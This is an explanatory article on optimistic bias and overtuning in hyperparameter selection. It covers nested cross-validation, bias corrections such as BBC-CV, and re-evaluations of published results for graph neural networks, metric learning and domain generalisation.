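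A simulation in EPFL's *Nested cross-validation*, a page of course material, shows both biases. It fits polynomials to 80 noisy points, chooses a degree from 1 to 10, and repeats this on 120 datasets. The selected polynomial's true mean squared error averages 0.0246. The flat cross-validation estimate averages 0.0232, which is too low. The nested estimate averages 0.0260, which is too high because the five outer folds leave only 64 points for training. On one further dataset the order was reversed, with estimates of 0.0225 for flat and 0.0208 for nested, so a single comparison can easily hide the average bias.

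### Tuning on data without signal

Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features, to imitate gene-expression studies. The features were pure noise, so the true accuracy of any classifier was known to be exactly 50 percent.

They tuned two classifiers, shrunken centroids and a support vector machine. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, after pulling the averages towards each other. They tuned its one hyper-parameter, the amount of shrinkage, by ten-fold cross-validation, and the support vector machine's two hyper-parameters by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each dataset, they took the setting with the lowest cross-validated error and compared that error with its error on 20,000 new samples.

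| Classifier | Mean error of the winner in cross-validation | Mean error on new samples | Datasets with a gap above 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

A researcher who reported the best tuning score would thus have claimed an average accuracy of about 62 percent for a shrunken centroids classifier that did no better than chance. The claimed accuracy would have been above 70 percent for 18.5 percent of the datasets. For the support vector machine, that share is 22.2 percent in the paper's results table but 38 percent in its abstract.

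These biases are large for searches over one or two hyper-parameters. Much of their size comes from the setting, where forty samples make every score noisy and no configuration is truly better than another. The result shows how biased flat cross-validation can be on small datasets, but it provides little evidence about a benchmark with thousands of examples.

With nested cross-validation, the error estimates were no longer too low. For shrunken centroids on pure noise, the estimated error was 54.2 percent and the true error was 50.0 percent. Varma and Simon also tested the support vector machine on data in which 10 of the 6,000 features differed between the classes. The nested estimate was 35.3 percent and the true error was 32.0 percent.

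Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates of the error to training on 39 samples instead of 40. This can't explain the overestimate on pure-noise data, where extra samples don't help. A more likely cause is that their outer loop leaves out one sample at a time, which leaves 19 samples in that sample's class and 20 in the other. The average of the 19 is slightly less precise and tends to lie slightly further from the left-out sample, so the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

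### Tuning too long on a small sample

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that noise in the tuning score can lead to the choice of a worse model, as well as inflate the winning score.

Most of their experiments use kernel ridge regression, which extends ridge regression to curved class boundaries by comparing examples with a similarity function called a kernel. The simple kernel has one scale for all features, while the many-parameter kernel has a separate scale for each. Every scale is a hyper-parameter, and so is the penalty strength.

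For the first experiment, they drew points in a plane from four overlapping clusters, two per class, so that even the best possible rule misclassifies about 12.4 percent of points. They generated 1,000 samples of 64 points and tuned the many-parameter kernel on each, adjusting the hyper-parameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. Averaged over the samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the error on new data reached its lowest point after about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. Although every step used cross-validation, the later steps fitted the hyper-parameters to chance features of the 64 points, which is overtuning.

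In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot fixed the training set at 256 points and scored a grid of configurations on 100 different validation sets of 64 points each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the scores closely matched the true error surface, so they had little bias. However, the best configuration on any single set could be far from the true optimum, and the resulting models ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted. With 256 validation points, the chosen configurations were much closer together. A bias that lowers every configuration's score by the same amount doesn't change which one is chosen, and Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a tuning score is at least as important as lack of bias.

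They then compared the two kernels on 13 benchmarks, each with 140 to 1,300 training examples. The simple kernel is a special case of the many-parameter one, so with perfect tuning the many-parameter kernel could never do worse. But it had a higher test error on ten of the 13 benchmarks, and on eight of those ten it also had the better tuning score. On the heart-disease benchmark, switching from the simple kernel to the many-parameter one lowered the tuning error (a sum of squared leave-one-out errors) from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the share of misclassified test examples from 16.7 to 22.8 percent. The extra hyper-parameters helped on an image benchmark, where the test error fell from 3.0 to 2.2 percent.

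The problem also occurs without cross-validation. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison with Gaussian process classifiers, which they tuned by maximising the evidence, a measure of how probable the training labels are under the model. The many-parameter version had higher evidence on all 13 benchmarks but also higher test error on nine of them.

### Two protocols that look harmless

Cawley and Talbot also tested two common evaluation protocols on these benchmarks. Each benchmark has 100 predefined training/test partitions (20 for the two largest), and the reference protocol tunes the hyper-parameters separately on each training set.

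In the "median" protocol, a researcher tunes on only the first five training sets, takes the median of each hyper-parameter, and uses those values for every partition. Many papers had used it since 2001, originally to save computing time. For kernel ridge regression, it gave a lower error than tuning separately on each partition on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The difference was usually a few tenths of a percentage point, but on heart disease it was one point, 15.7 instead of 16.7 percent.

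A difference of a few tenths of a point was enough to put one classifier clearly ahead. When Cawley and Talbot tuned every classifier afresh, kernel ridge regression and two others were practically tied, with average ranks between 1.9 and 2.1. When they switched only kernel ridge regression to the median protocol, its average rank improved to 1.2 and its lead became statistically significant.

Part of the advantage comes from leakage, because examples used for tuning in the first five partitions reappear in the test sets of other partitions. To see whether this was the only cause, Cawley and Talbot ran the protocol on synthetic data in which no training set shared a point with any test set. The median protocol still gave a clearly lower error, because the median of five noisy choices is a better configuration than a typical single choice. The measured accuracy is real for that configuration,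 but a user with only one training set wouldn't normally get that accuracy.

The advantage from the median protocol also does not cancel out when every method uses it. On five of the 13 benchmarks, the protocol helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than the Gaussian process classifier. It also helped most where tuning was least reliable. Cawley and Talbot tuned kernel ridge regression on different numbers of repeated random 90/10 splits. With fresh tuning and five splits or fewer, kernel ridge regression did worse than the competing methods, but this weakness did not show under the median protocol.

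In the "external" protocol, a researcher tunes the hyper-parameters once on all the data, perhaps in a preliminary study, and then keeps them fixed during cross-validation, so the test folds have already influenced the choice. This protocol gave a lower error than tuning inside each fold on all 13 benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. The largest difference was 1.2 percentage points, on breast cancer. On a thyroid benchmark, the error was 4.3 percent with tuning inside each fold and 3.7 percent with the external protocol. Only two hyper-parameters were tuned, yet many of these differences are as large as those between competing methods on the same data.

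### Correcting the winning score without an outer loop

Nested cross-validation avoids this optimism but requires training many more models. Some researchers have instead tried to estimate the optimism from results that flat cross-validation already produces, and subtract it from the best score.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, treat each fold as a small rehearsal of the selection. Let $\mathrm{acc}_k(\lambda)$ be the accuracy of configuration $\lambda$ on fold k, and $\hat\lambda$ the overall winner. In terms of accuracy, their estimate of the optimism is

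$$\hat B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_\lambda \mathrm{acc}_k(\lambda) - \mathrm{acc}_k(\hat\lambda)\Big],$$

and the corrected accuracy is $\mathrm{CV}(\hat\lambda) - \hat B$. It takes no further training.

They tested the correction on gene-expression data from 128 tissue samples, using half for ten-fold cross-validation and half for testing. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7 percent, and the test error was 8 percent. The correction added 2.7 points to the cross-validation error, giving 7.4 percent. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3 percent and the test error 7.8 percent.

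The correction did less well in some of their simulations. With 40 samples, 1,000 features and no signal, the true error was 50 percent, but the lowest cross-validation error for nearest neighbours was 43.0 percent. The correction raised this to 57.7 percent, which was well too high. With five folds instead of ten, the corrected estimate was 52.4 percent.

The 50 equally good configurations show why this happens. With 900 emails in ten folds of 90, flat cross-validation reports 83.0 percent on average, while the best score within each fold averages 89.5 percent. The difference of 6.5 points is the estimated optimism, but the real optimism is 3.0 points, so the corrected accuracy is 76.5 percent instead of 80. In general, a fold has only 1/K of the examples, so its scores are $\sqrt K$ times as noisy, and for equally good configurations the correction is too large by a factor of about $\sqrt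 K - 1$. This is 2.2 for ten folds and 1.2 for five, close to the results of the nearest-neighbour simulation.

With very small folds, the correction can produce impossible error rates. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that in leave-one-out cross-validation, at least one configuration will probably get any given example right. The method then doubles the error, so an error of 70 percent becomes 140 percent.

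Their own method, bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV), repeats the selection on resampled predictions:

1. Run flat cross-validation and store every prediction in a table with one row per example and one column per configuration.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. About 63 percent of the examples appear at least once.
3. Find the configuration with the highest accuracy on the drawn rows.
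4. Record its accuracy on the rows that were not drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for instance 1,000, and average the recorded accuracies.

Step 4 serves the same purpose as the outer test fold, because it scores the chosen configuration on rows that were not used to choose it. The final model is the same as in flat cross-validation. With 64 configurations and ten folds, the procedure takes 641 trainings including the final model, while nested cross-validation with nine inner folds takes 6,411.

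Tsamardinos and colleagues tested BBC-CV on simulated predictions in 196 settings, with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. Flat cross-validation overestimated accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points in the smallest samples, and its bias shrank towards zero as the samples grew. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV tended to underestimate accuracy, by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 examples. A resample contains fewer distinct examples than the full table, so the selection in step 3 is noisier and tends to pick a slightly worse configuration. Smaller training sets can't explain the underestimate, since the simulation trained no models. The Tibshirani correction was too weak with 20 or 40 examples and too strong with 60 or more.

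A second test used 1,060 small datasets of 20 to 500 examples each, drawn from nine real datasets. It tried 610 configurations on each and involved training more than 135 million models in total. Flat cross-validation overestimated AUC with up to 100 examples. BBC-CV and nested cross-validation both had a low bias, though it varied between datasets. With 40 examples, even nested cross-validation overestimated AUC by about 0.03 on two of the datasets.

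The accuracies recorded in step 5 also give a confidence interval, which was mostly somewhat wider than necessary in these tests. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster variant that resamples whole folds instead of single examples, so it has only ten rows to draw from in ten-fold cross-validation.

McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the spread of the scores from only the upper half of the candidates and multiply it by $m_C$. If the winner's lead over a baseline model is smaller than this product, chance alone could explain the lead. In simulated regressions with no real differences between candidates, the formula closely matched the best candidate's average lead. It assumes that the scores are independent and have no extreme outliers. When a check on the scores fails, they recommend using nested cross-validation or the bootstrap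 instead.

These corrections account only for configurations whose scores or predictions the researcher kept. If the researcher also tried twenty other configurations by hand and deleted the results, the correction will be too small.

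## How did published accuracies change when tuning and testing were separated?

When researchers reran published methods without using the test data for tuning, most accuracies fell by a few points and the leads of newer methods shrank. The reruns usually changed other things too, such as the input features and the splits, so the drops don't measure only how much tuning on the test data had inflated the accuracies. The re-evaluation of graph neural networks by Errica and colleagues shows both points, because one network's developers had documented exactly how they got their figures.

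### The original GIN accuracies

That network is the graph isomorphism network (GIN). Each layer sums the feature vectors of every node's neighbours and transforms the sum with a small neural network. Xu, Hu and colleagues introduced GIN in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), which shows that sums can distinguish neighbourhoods that look identical after averaging or taking the maximum. The paper's table of accuracies on nine datasets is captioned "Test set classification accuracies".

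According to the same paper, these are validation accuracies averaged over ten folds. Xu and colleagues used no test set, according to the notes to the published code. They trained on nine folds and measured accuracy on the tenth after each epoch (one pass over the training data), doing this once for each fold to get ten curves. They then averaged the curves and reported the accuracy at the epoch where the average was highest.

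This is flat cross-validation, with the number of epochs as one of the hyper-parameters. The others were the batch size, the dropout rate and, on the molecule and protein datasets, the layer width, which makes four or eight combinations per dataset. Every epoch of every combination is a candidate, so 250 epochs would give at least 1,000 candidates, though neighbouring epochs have very similar scores. The team also chose how to merge the node features into one description of the graph, using sums for molecules and proteins and averages for social networks "due to better test performance".

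Xu and colleagues said they had no test set because the datasets were small. MUTAG has only 188 molecules, and they described tuning on a validation set of 18 as "extremely unstable". This is a fair objection to a single small split, since a score on 18 molecules has a standard error of about 7 points at an accuracy of 89 percent. Inner cross-validation, however, would have scored each configuration on about 170 molecules, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The objection is also weak for larger datasets such as COLLAB, where a tenth of the training fold is 450 graphs.

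Errica and colleagues checked the papers and code of three other networks. They found that DGCNN's published figures were test accuracies. They could not tell whether the same was true of ECC or of DiffPool, a network that repeatedly merges nodes into clusters. They found no tuning code for any of the four networks.

### GIN's accuracies in the rerun

In the rerun, Errica and colleagues tuned every network on a tenth of each training fold and tested it on the outer test folds. The nodes in the social networks have no features, so the team ran those datasets twice, once giving every node the same feature and once using each node's degree, meaning its number of neighbours. The original GIN experiments used degrees on the IMDB and COLLAB datasets and constant features on the REDDIT datasets. The table uses whichever of the two runs is closer to the original.

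| Dataset | Graphs | GIN as published (%) | GIN in the rerun (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 2.9 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 2.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 75.1 | 71.2 | 3.9 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 3.8 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 80.2 | 75.6 | 4.6 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| REDDIT-5K | 5,000 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 3.7 |

When tuning and testing were separated, GIN's accuracy fell on all seven datasets used in both the original evaluation and the re-evaluation, by 3.9 points on average. Adding node degrees as input features on the two REDDIT datasets reduced the drops to 2.5 and 1.4 points.

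GIN still did well against the other networks. It was the most accurate of the five networks on seven of the nine datasets in the rerun when the social datasets had degrees as features. DGCNN was the most accurate on D&D, a protein dataset, and DiffPool on PROTEINS.

On the five datasets that both evaluations cover, GIN's average lead over DGCNN fell from 5.0 points to 2.7 in the rerun. The 5.0-point lead comes from *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, which compared GIN's validation accuracies with DGCNN accuracies copied from the original DGCNN paper. On NCI1, DGCNN's accuracy rose from 74.4 to 76.4 percent in the rerun.

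The comparison with GraphSAGE changed less. Xu and colleagues had trained a close variant of GraphSAGE themselves and chosen its figures in the same way as GIN's. On the four datasets with results in both evaluations, GIN's average lead fell from 2.4 points in the original to 1.9 in the rerun. This small change is consistent with both networks having gained about equally from the original protocol, though the comparison is rough because the two versions of GraphSAGE differ.

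### Baselines that ignore the graph's structure

Errica and colleagues also tested simple baselines that do not use the connections between nodes. On D&D, PROTEINS and NCI1, the baseline counts the nodes of each type in a graph and classifies the counts with a small neural network. On ENZYMES and the social datasets, it transforms each node's features separately, adds up the results and classifies the sum.

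| Dataset | Baseline (%) | Best graph network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4 | 76.6 (DGCNN) |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 73.7 (DiffPool) |
| ENZYMES | 65.2 | 59.6 (GIN) |
| NCI1 | 69.8 | 80.0 (GIN) |
| IMDB-BINARY, with degrees | 70.8 | 71.2 (GIN) |
| IMDB-MULTI, with degrees | 49.1 | 48.5 (GIN) |
| COLLAB, with degrees | 70.2 | 75.6 (GIN) |
| REDDIT-BINARY, with degrees | 82.2 | 89.9 (GIN) |
| REDDIT-5K, with degrees | 52.2 | 56.1 (GIN) |

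The baseline beat every network on D&D, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, and narrowly on IMDB-MULTI. On PROTEINS, GIN's published accuracy of 76.2 percent is higher than the baseline's 75.8 percent, but GIN reached only 73.3 percent in the rerun. Comparing the baseline with the published figure would therefore have led a researcher to conclude that GIN was better.

If the baseline wins, either the task doesn't depend on the graph's structure or the networks fail to use structure that would help. Errica and colleagues favour the second explanation for the three chemical datasets, because chemists know that structure affects a molecule's properties. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from small gains on these datasets until a network clearly beats the baseline.

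On NCI1, by contrast, the baseline was 10.2 points behind GIN, and even the weakest network beat it by more than 6 points. With 10,000 hidden units and no regularisation, the baseline still reached only about 67 percent accuracy on its training data, while GIN fitted that data almost perfectly. The connections in these molecules therefore carry information beyond the node types.

The baseline may have had an advantage in tuning, because the hyper-parameter values listed for it on D&D, PROTEINS and NCI1 make 108 combinations, compared with 32 for GIN. A larger search can find a better configuration, which could explain some of the baseline's lead of about 2 points on D&D and PROTEINS. The lead is also smaller than the variation in accuracy between folds.

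### What caused the gaps

Reporting validation scores as test scores must have raised GIN's published figures somewhat, but probably not by 3.9 points. The formula for the expected maximum of many noisy scores gives a rough estimate of this effect. If 1,000 equally good candidates compete on COLLAB and the 5,000 predictions behind each score are independent, each score has a standard error of 0.56 points. The highest score would then be 1.8 points too high if the candidates' errors were uncorrelated, and 0.6 points too high if their correlation were 0.9. Both estimates are well below the 4.6-point fall in GIN's accuracy on COLLAB.

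On IMDB-BINARY, which has 1,000 graphs, the same calculation gives 4.4 points if errors are unrelated and 1.4 points if their correlation is 0.9. The lower figure is more realistic, since most candidates are neighbouring epochs of the same training runs. By this calculation, selection optimism should be much smaller on COLLAB than on IMDB-BINARY, but accuracy fell more on COLLAB. The true optimism could be higher, because the calculation leaves out the randomness of training, which makes a network's accuracy jump from epoch to epoch. Even so, other causes probably account for much of the gap on the larger datasets.

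Input features can change accuracy far more than this. On IMDB-BINARY, adding node degrees raised the baseline from 50.7 to 70.8 percent and DGCNN from 53.3 to 69.2 percent. It also changed the best network from GraphSAGE to GIN. The features may differ even in the table rows where they appear to match. In the original GIN experiments, each possible degree had its own input, whereas Errica and colleagues describe their feature only as the node degree.

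The rerun also used different folds and trained its final networks on 81 percent of the graphs instead of 90 percent. Training on less data lowers the rerun's accuracies, and this effect is separate from removing the optimistic bias from tuning on test data.

The searches also differed. The original GIN always had five layers, while the rerun also tried shallower versions. On the chemical datasets, the original search included 16-unit layers, which the rerun left out. The original search chose one epoch for all ten folds from a curve averaged over them, while the rerun used a separate small held-out set to decide when to stop each training run. Averaging over ten folds reduces noise, so the shared epoch may have been better chosen as well as optimistically scored. Cawley and Talbot's median protocol had the same two effects.

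To isolate the effect of reporting validation scores, a researcher would need a single set of runs with the same folds, features and grid. They would then compare the selected configuration's tuning score with its accuracy on graphs not used to select it. Errica and colleagues come closest when they compare their own average validation and test accuracies. The validation accuracy was equal or higher in every case, as expected from theory. However, this comparison measures the optimism from tuning on one small split in each fold, and doesn't show how much the original ten-fold procedure produced.

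### Current practice in graph classification

Recent papers still use different protocols. *SiGMA* (Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber, 2026) used the protocol of Errica and colleagues to compare a new network with GIN, GraphSAGE and two others. The new network combines several ways of passing information between nodes and learns how much weight to give each. It had the highest accuracy on four of seven datasets, by 1.0 to 1.4 points.

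The paper also contains a simpler comparison that uses half of each dataset for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. In this comparison, the older networks all used one fixed training recipe, while SiGMA's figures came from the better of two learning rates. On ENZYMES, SiGMA led the best older network by 5.7 points here, but by only 1.4 points when every network was tuned separately for each fold. The amount of training data also differed between the two comparisons, so tuning may not explain all of the change in SiGMA's lead.

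For GIN, Pellegrin and colleagues obtained 73.4 percent on PROTEINS, 80.4 on NCI1, 71.1 on IMDB-BINARY and 76.5 on COLLAB, all within a point of the figures from Errica and colleagues. Two independent teams therefore found lower accuracies than the original on these four datasets. But GIN reached 92.5 percent on REDDIT-BINARY, which matches the original 92.4, so the 5.4-point fall that Errica and colleagues found on that dataset can't be mainly an effect of separating tuning from testing.

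Papers that used the same protocol did not always get the same results. GIN's accuracy on ENZYMES was 45.4 percent for Pellegrin and colleagues and 59.6 percent for Errica and colleagues, who used 18 additional node features on that dataset. GraphSAGE's accuracy on COLLAB was 52.5 percent for Pellegrin and colleagues and 73.9 percent for Errica and colleagues. Differences in features or implementation probably caused these gaps. Separating tuning from testing prevents optimistic scores, but two papers' figures are comparable only if the inputs and code also match.

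The newer comparison has no baseline that ignores graph structure. Its best accuracies on D&D, PROTEINS and ENZYMES are 74.7, 73.9 and 52.4 percent, all below those of the simple baselines from 2019. The folds and possibly the features differ, so the accuracies are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that networks now outperform the baselines on these datasets.

A fixed three-way split is another way to keep test data out of tuning. In *Beyond Oversquashing*, Nagar, Lin and Levie (2026) split four graph datasets into 50 percent training, 25 percent validation and 25 percent test data. They gave every network six layers and about the same number of parameters, so that differences in accuracy would reflect how the networks pass information. Their own network led GIN by 11.8 points on ENZYMES but by about a point or less on the other three datasets. Their accuracies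 are hard to compare with results from ten-fold cross-validation because the networks trained on only half the data.

Some papers still report ten-fold scores without a separate tuning split, at least for small datasets. Wang and Fan (2024), in *Graph Classification via Reference Distribution Learning*, say that papers in the field typically report the best average accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation. They kept a separate test set for most of their datasets because they considered this more realistic. For MUTAG and PTC-MR they used the original GIN procedure, because the test sets would have contained only 18 and 34 graphs.

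Wang and Fan's table also seems to mix validation and test scores. It gives GIN's accuracy on PROTEINS as 76.2 percent with a standard deviation of 2.8, the same figures published in 2018. If Wang and Fan copied them, the table compares a validation score for GIN with a test score of 82.6 percent for their own method, which would favour GIN.

The next table collects GIN's accuracies from these papers.

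| Source | How the reported accuracy was measured | PROTEINS | IMDB-BINARY | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* | Flat ten-fold cross-validation | 76.2 | 75.1 | – |
| Errica and colleagues | Ten outer folds, held-out tuning split | 73.3 | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| Wang and Fan | Separate test set, possibly with copied figures | 76.2 | 64.3 | – |
| Pellegrin and colleagues | Ten outer folds, held-out tuning split | 73.4 | 71.1 | 45.4 |
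| Pellegrin and colleagues | Split of 50/25/25 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 41.9 |
| Nagar and colleagues | Split of 50/25/25 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 31.9 |

The accuracies on PROTEINS differ by at most 4.3 points, while those on ENZYMES differ by 27.7 points even though every ENZYMES figure comes from a protocol with separate test data. A researcher comparing a new network with GIN therefore needs to rerun GIN under the same conditions.

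### Metric learning

Metric learning had a similar problem on a larger scale. It trains a network to place images of the same class close together, including images from classes absent from training. A common measure is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that researchers usually trained on half of the classes and tested on the other half, with no validation data. Those researchers checked the test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value.

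Papers from the preceding four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of much older methods, but they had also switched to stronger networks. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the older GoogleNet scored 41.1 percent before any metric learning, while the newer BN-Inception scored 51.1 percent. A new method tested on BN-Inception therefore started with a 10-point advantage over an old method tested on GoogleNet.

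Musgrave and colleagues reran the methods with the same network and image processing. They tuned each method with 50 steps of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which configuration to try next. They scored each configuration by four-fold cross-validation on the training classes, assigning whole classes to each fold. They then trained the winning configuration ten times and evaluated it on the test classes.

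The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes apart pairs from different classes. It reached 68.1 percent on the bird dataset, while the other 13 methods, most of them much newer, reached between 63.2 and 67.7 percent. On a dataset of car models the newer methods did better, and the best of them reached 85.5 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for the contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues concluded that progress had been marginal. The rerun removed the test data from tuning and equalised the networks at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

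*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021), by the same team, found smaller differences between methods than earlier papers had suggested. In this setting, a model has labelled data from one source, such as product photos, and only unlabelled data from the source it must work on. Without labels from the new source, researchers have to tune on an indirect measure of accuracy. Choosing configurations this way reduced accuracy by more than the methods differed from one another.

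### Domain generalisation

In domain generalisation, a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must then work on a domain it has never seen. It might train on photos, paintings and cartoons, for example, and then classify sketches. Tuning is difficult because any data held out from the training set comes from the training domains rather than the new one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of tuning:

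- **Held-out split:** they set aside a fifth of each training domain and scored the configurations on it.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation:** they left out each training domain in turn, scored the configurations on it, averaged the scores, and retrained the winner on all the training domains.
- **Tuning on the test domain:** they scored the configurations on held-out examples from the test domain. To limit the advantage, they allowed one score per configuration, at the end of training.

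For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random configurations, and they repeated the whole search three times. The version of the paper published in 2021 covers 14 methods and seven datasets. One of the methods is ordinary training, which pools the data from all training domains and uses no special technique to help the model generalise.

| Tuning data | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | CORAL, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
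|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out split of the training domains | 66.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test domain | 68.7 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average when tuned on a held-out split. CORAL, which makes the features from different domains statistically similar, scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary training. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, often without explaining how the methods were tuned.

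Colored MNIST shows how access to the test domain can create such a gain. Its images are handwritten digits whose colour helps to predict the label, but in one domain the relation between colour and label is reversed. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find patterns that hold in every domain, so it should learn to ignore colour. Its lead over ordinary training was 0.5 points with tuning on a held-out split and 9.9 points with tuning on the test domain. When the reversed domain is the test domain, models that rely on colour score best on the held-out split, so tuning on that split favours configurations that will fail on the test domain. Test-domain scores show which IRM configurations ignore colour, but nobody would have those scores for a new domain.

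Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gave lower accuracy than the simpler held-out split, by an average of 3.4 points for ordinary training. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. During tuning, each model trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so the best configuration may differ between them. With three domains in total, each model trains on only one during tuning.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their code as DomainBed. Later papers used it to test new methods under the same conditions, and some found clear improvements. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) averaged a network's weights over many training steps, which they chose using held-out data from the training domains. Across the five non-digit datasets, their method's accuracy averaged 66.9 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for ordinary training in DomainBed.

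## Does a single held-out split choose worse settings than cross-validation?

On small datasets, tuning on a single held-out split gives worse settings than cross-validation, typically lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point. With several thousand examples, the drop is usually too small to matter. It is also much smaller than the error in the tuning scores, because the scores can be far too high and still rank the configurations correctly. The quality of the chosen configuration therefore needs to be measured separately from the error in the reported accuracy.

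### Overtuning, test regret and the validation-test gap

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define these measures by following a search step by step. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the configurations in the order in which the researcher tries them. Each has a tuning score $\hat a(\lambda)$ and a true accuracy $a(\lambda)$ on new data. The leader after t steps, $\lambda_t^*$, is the configuration with the highest tuning score so far. The paper works with errors, but in terms of accuracy the definitions become

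$$\begin{aligned}
\text{validation-test gap}_t &= \hat a(\lambda_t^*) - a(\lambda_t^*)\\
\text{test regret}_t &= \max_{s\le t} a(\lambda_s) - a(\lambda_t^*)\\
\text{overtuning}_t &= \max_{s\le t} a(\lambda_s^*) - a(\lambda_t^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The validation-test gap, which the paper calls meta-overfitting, is how much the leader's validation score overstates its accuracy. Averaged over many searches, this gap is the selection optimism, apart from any effect of a refit. Test regret compares the leader with the best configuration tried so far. Overtuning compares it only with earlier leaders, so it measures how much accuracy the researcher lost by not stopping sooner.

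Suppose a researcher tries five configurations of the spam filter and scores each on 90 emails. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Step | Tuning score | True accuracy | Leader | Validation-test gap | Test regret | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4 | 83 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 86 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 88 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 88.9 | 85 | 4 | 3.9 | 3 | 1 |
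| 5 | 90.0 | 82 | 5 | 8.0 | 6 | 4 |

Configuration 3 is the best of the five, but it never ranks first because its tuning score is unlucky. This causes test regret without overtuning, because stopping earlier wouldn't have helped. Configurations 4 and 5 then take the lead through lucky scores, although both are worse than configuration 2. By the end, the tuning score has risen by 5.6 points and the true accuracy has fallen by 1 point.

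To compare searches on different datasets, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any leader achieved over the first configuration:

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{\max_{s\le t} a(\lambda_s^*) - a(\lambda_1)} .$$

The largest improvement in the example is 3 points, from 83 to 86 percent. Relative overtuning is therefore 1/3 after step 4 and 4/3 after step 5. A value of 1 means the whole improvement has been lost, and a higher value means the researcher would have done better to keep the first configuration.

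A large gap between tuning scores and true accuracy doesn't imply a bad choice. In an example from the paper, restated as accuracies, two configurations score 70 and 80 percent in tuning but have true accuracies of 60 and 65 percent. The gaps are 10 and 15 points, yet the search picks the better configuration. But overtuning does require some gap, because if scores were exact, each new top-scoring configuration would be at least as good as the one it replaced.

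Low overtuning also doesn't imply a good search. A researcher who tries one configuration and gets 65 percent test accuracy has no overtuning. Suppose another researcher tries ten, and the configuration with the best validation score partway through has 80 percent test accuracy, but the one finally selected has 78 percent. That search has 2 points of overtuning but produces a much better model. Test regret is more useful than overtuning for comparing two ways of scoring the same configurations.

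### Why noisy scores often choose well

The choice between just two configurations shows why regret tends to be much smaller than the gap. Suppose one configuration is d more accurate than the other, and exactly one of the two is correct on a share q of emails. On m tuning emails, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation s of about $\sqrt{q/m}$. The worse configuration wins with a probability of about $\Phi(-d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so

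$$\text{expected test regret} \approx d\,\Phi(-d/s) .$$

If q is 10 percent and d is 1 point, the worse configuration is chosen about 38 percent of the time with 90 emails and about 17 percent of the time with 900. The expected losses are 0.38 and 0.17 points. With a larger d, a wrong choice loses more accuracy but is less likely. For any d, the expected loss is at most about 0.17s, which is 0.57 points with 90 emails and 0.18 with 900.

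The figures for 900 emails again treat the cross-validation predictions as independent. The regret can be larger with many configurations, because the best one has to score higher than all the others. Still, the calculation gives the right order of magnitude for the experiments below, where moving from one split to five-fold cross-validation gains about half a point.

### How often does tuning go too far?

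Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. Each collection records a tuning score and a test score for every configuration, so the test score can stand in for the true accuracy. The searches were random or used a fixed grid, and covered from about 29 to 62,208 configurations.

About 60 percent of the runs showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning stayed below 0.1 in 70 percent of runs, and in 90 percent it stayed below 1. In the remaining 10 percent, the search ended with a configuration no better than the first one tried.

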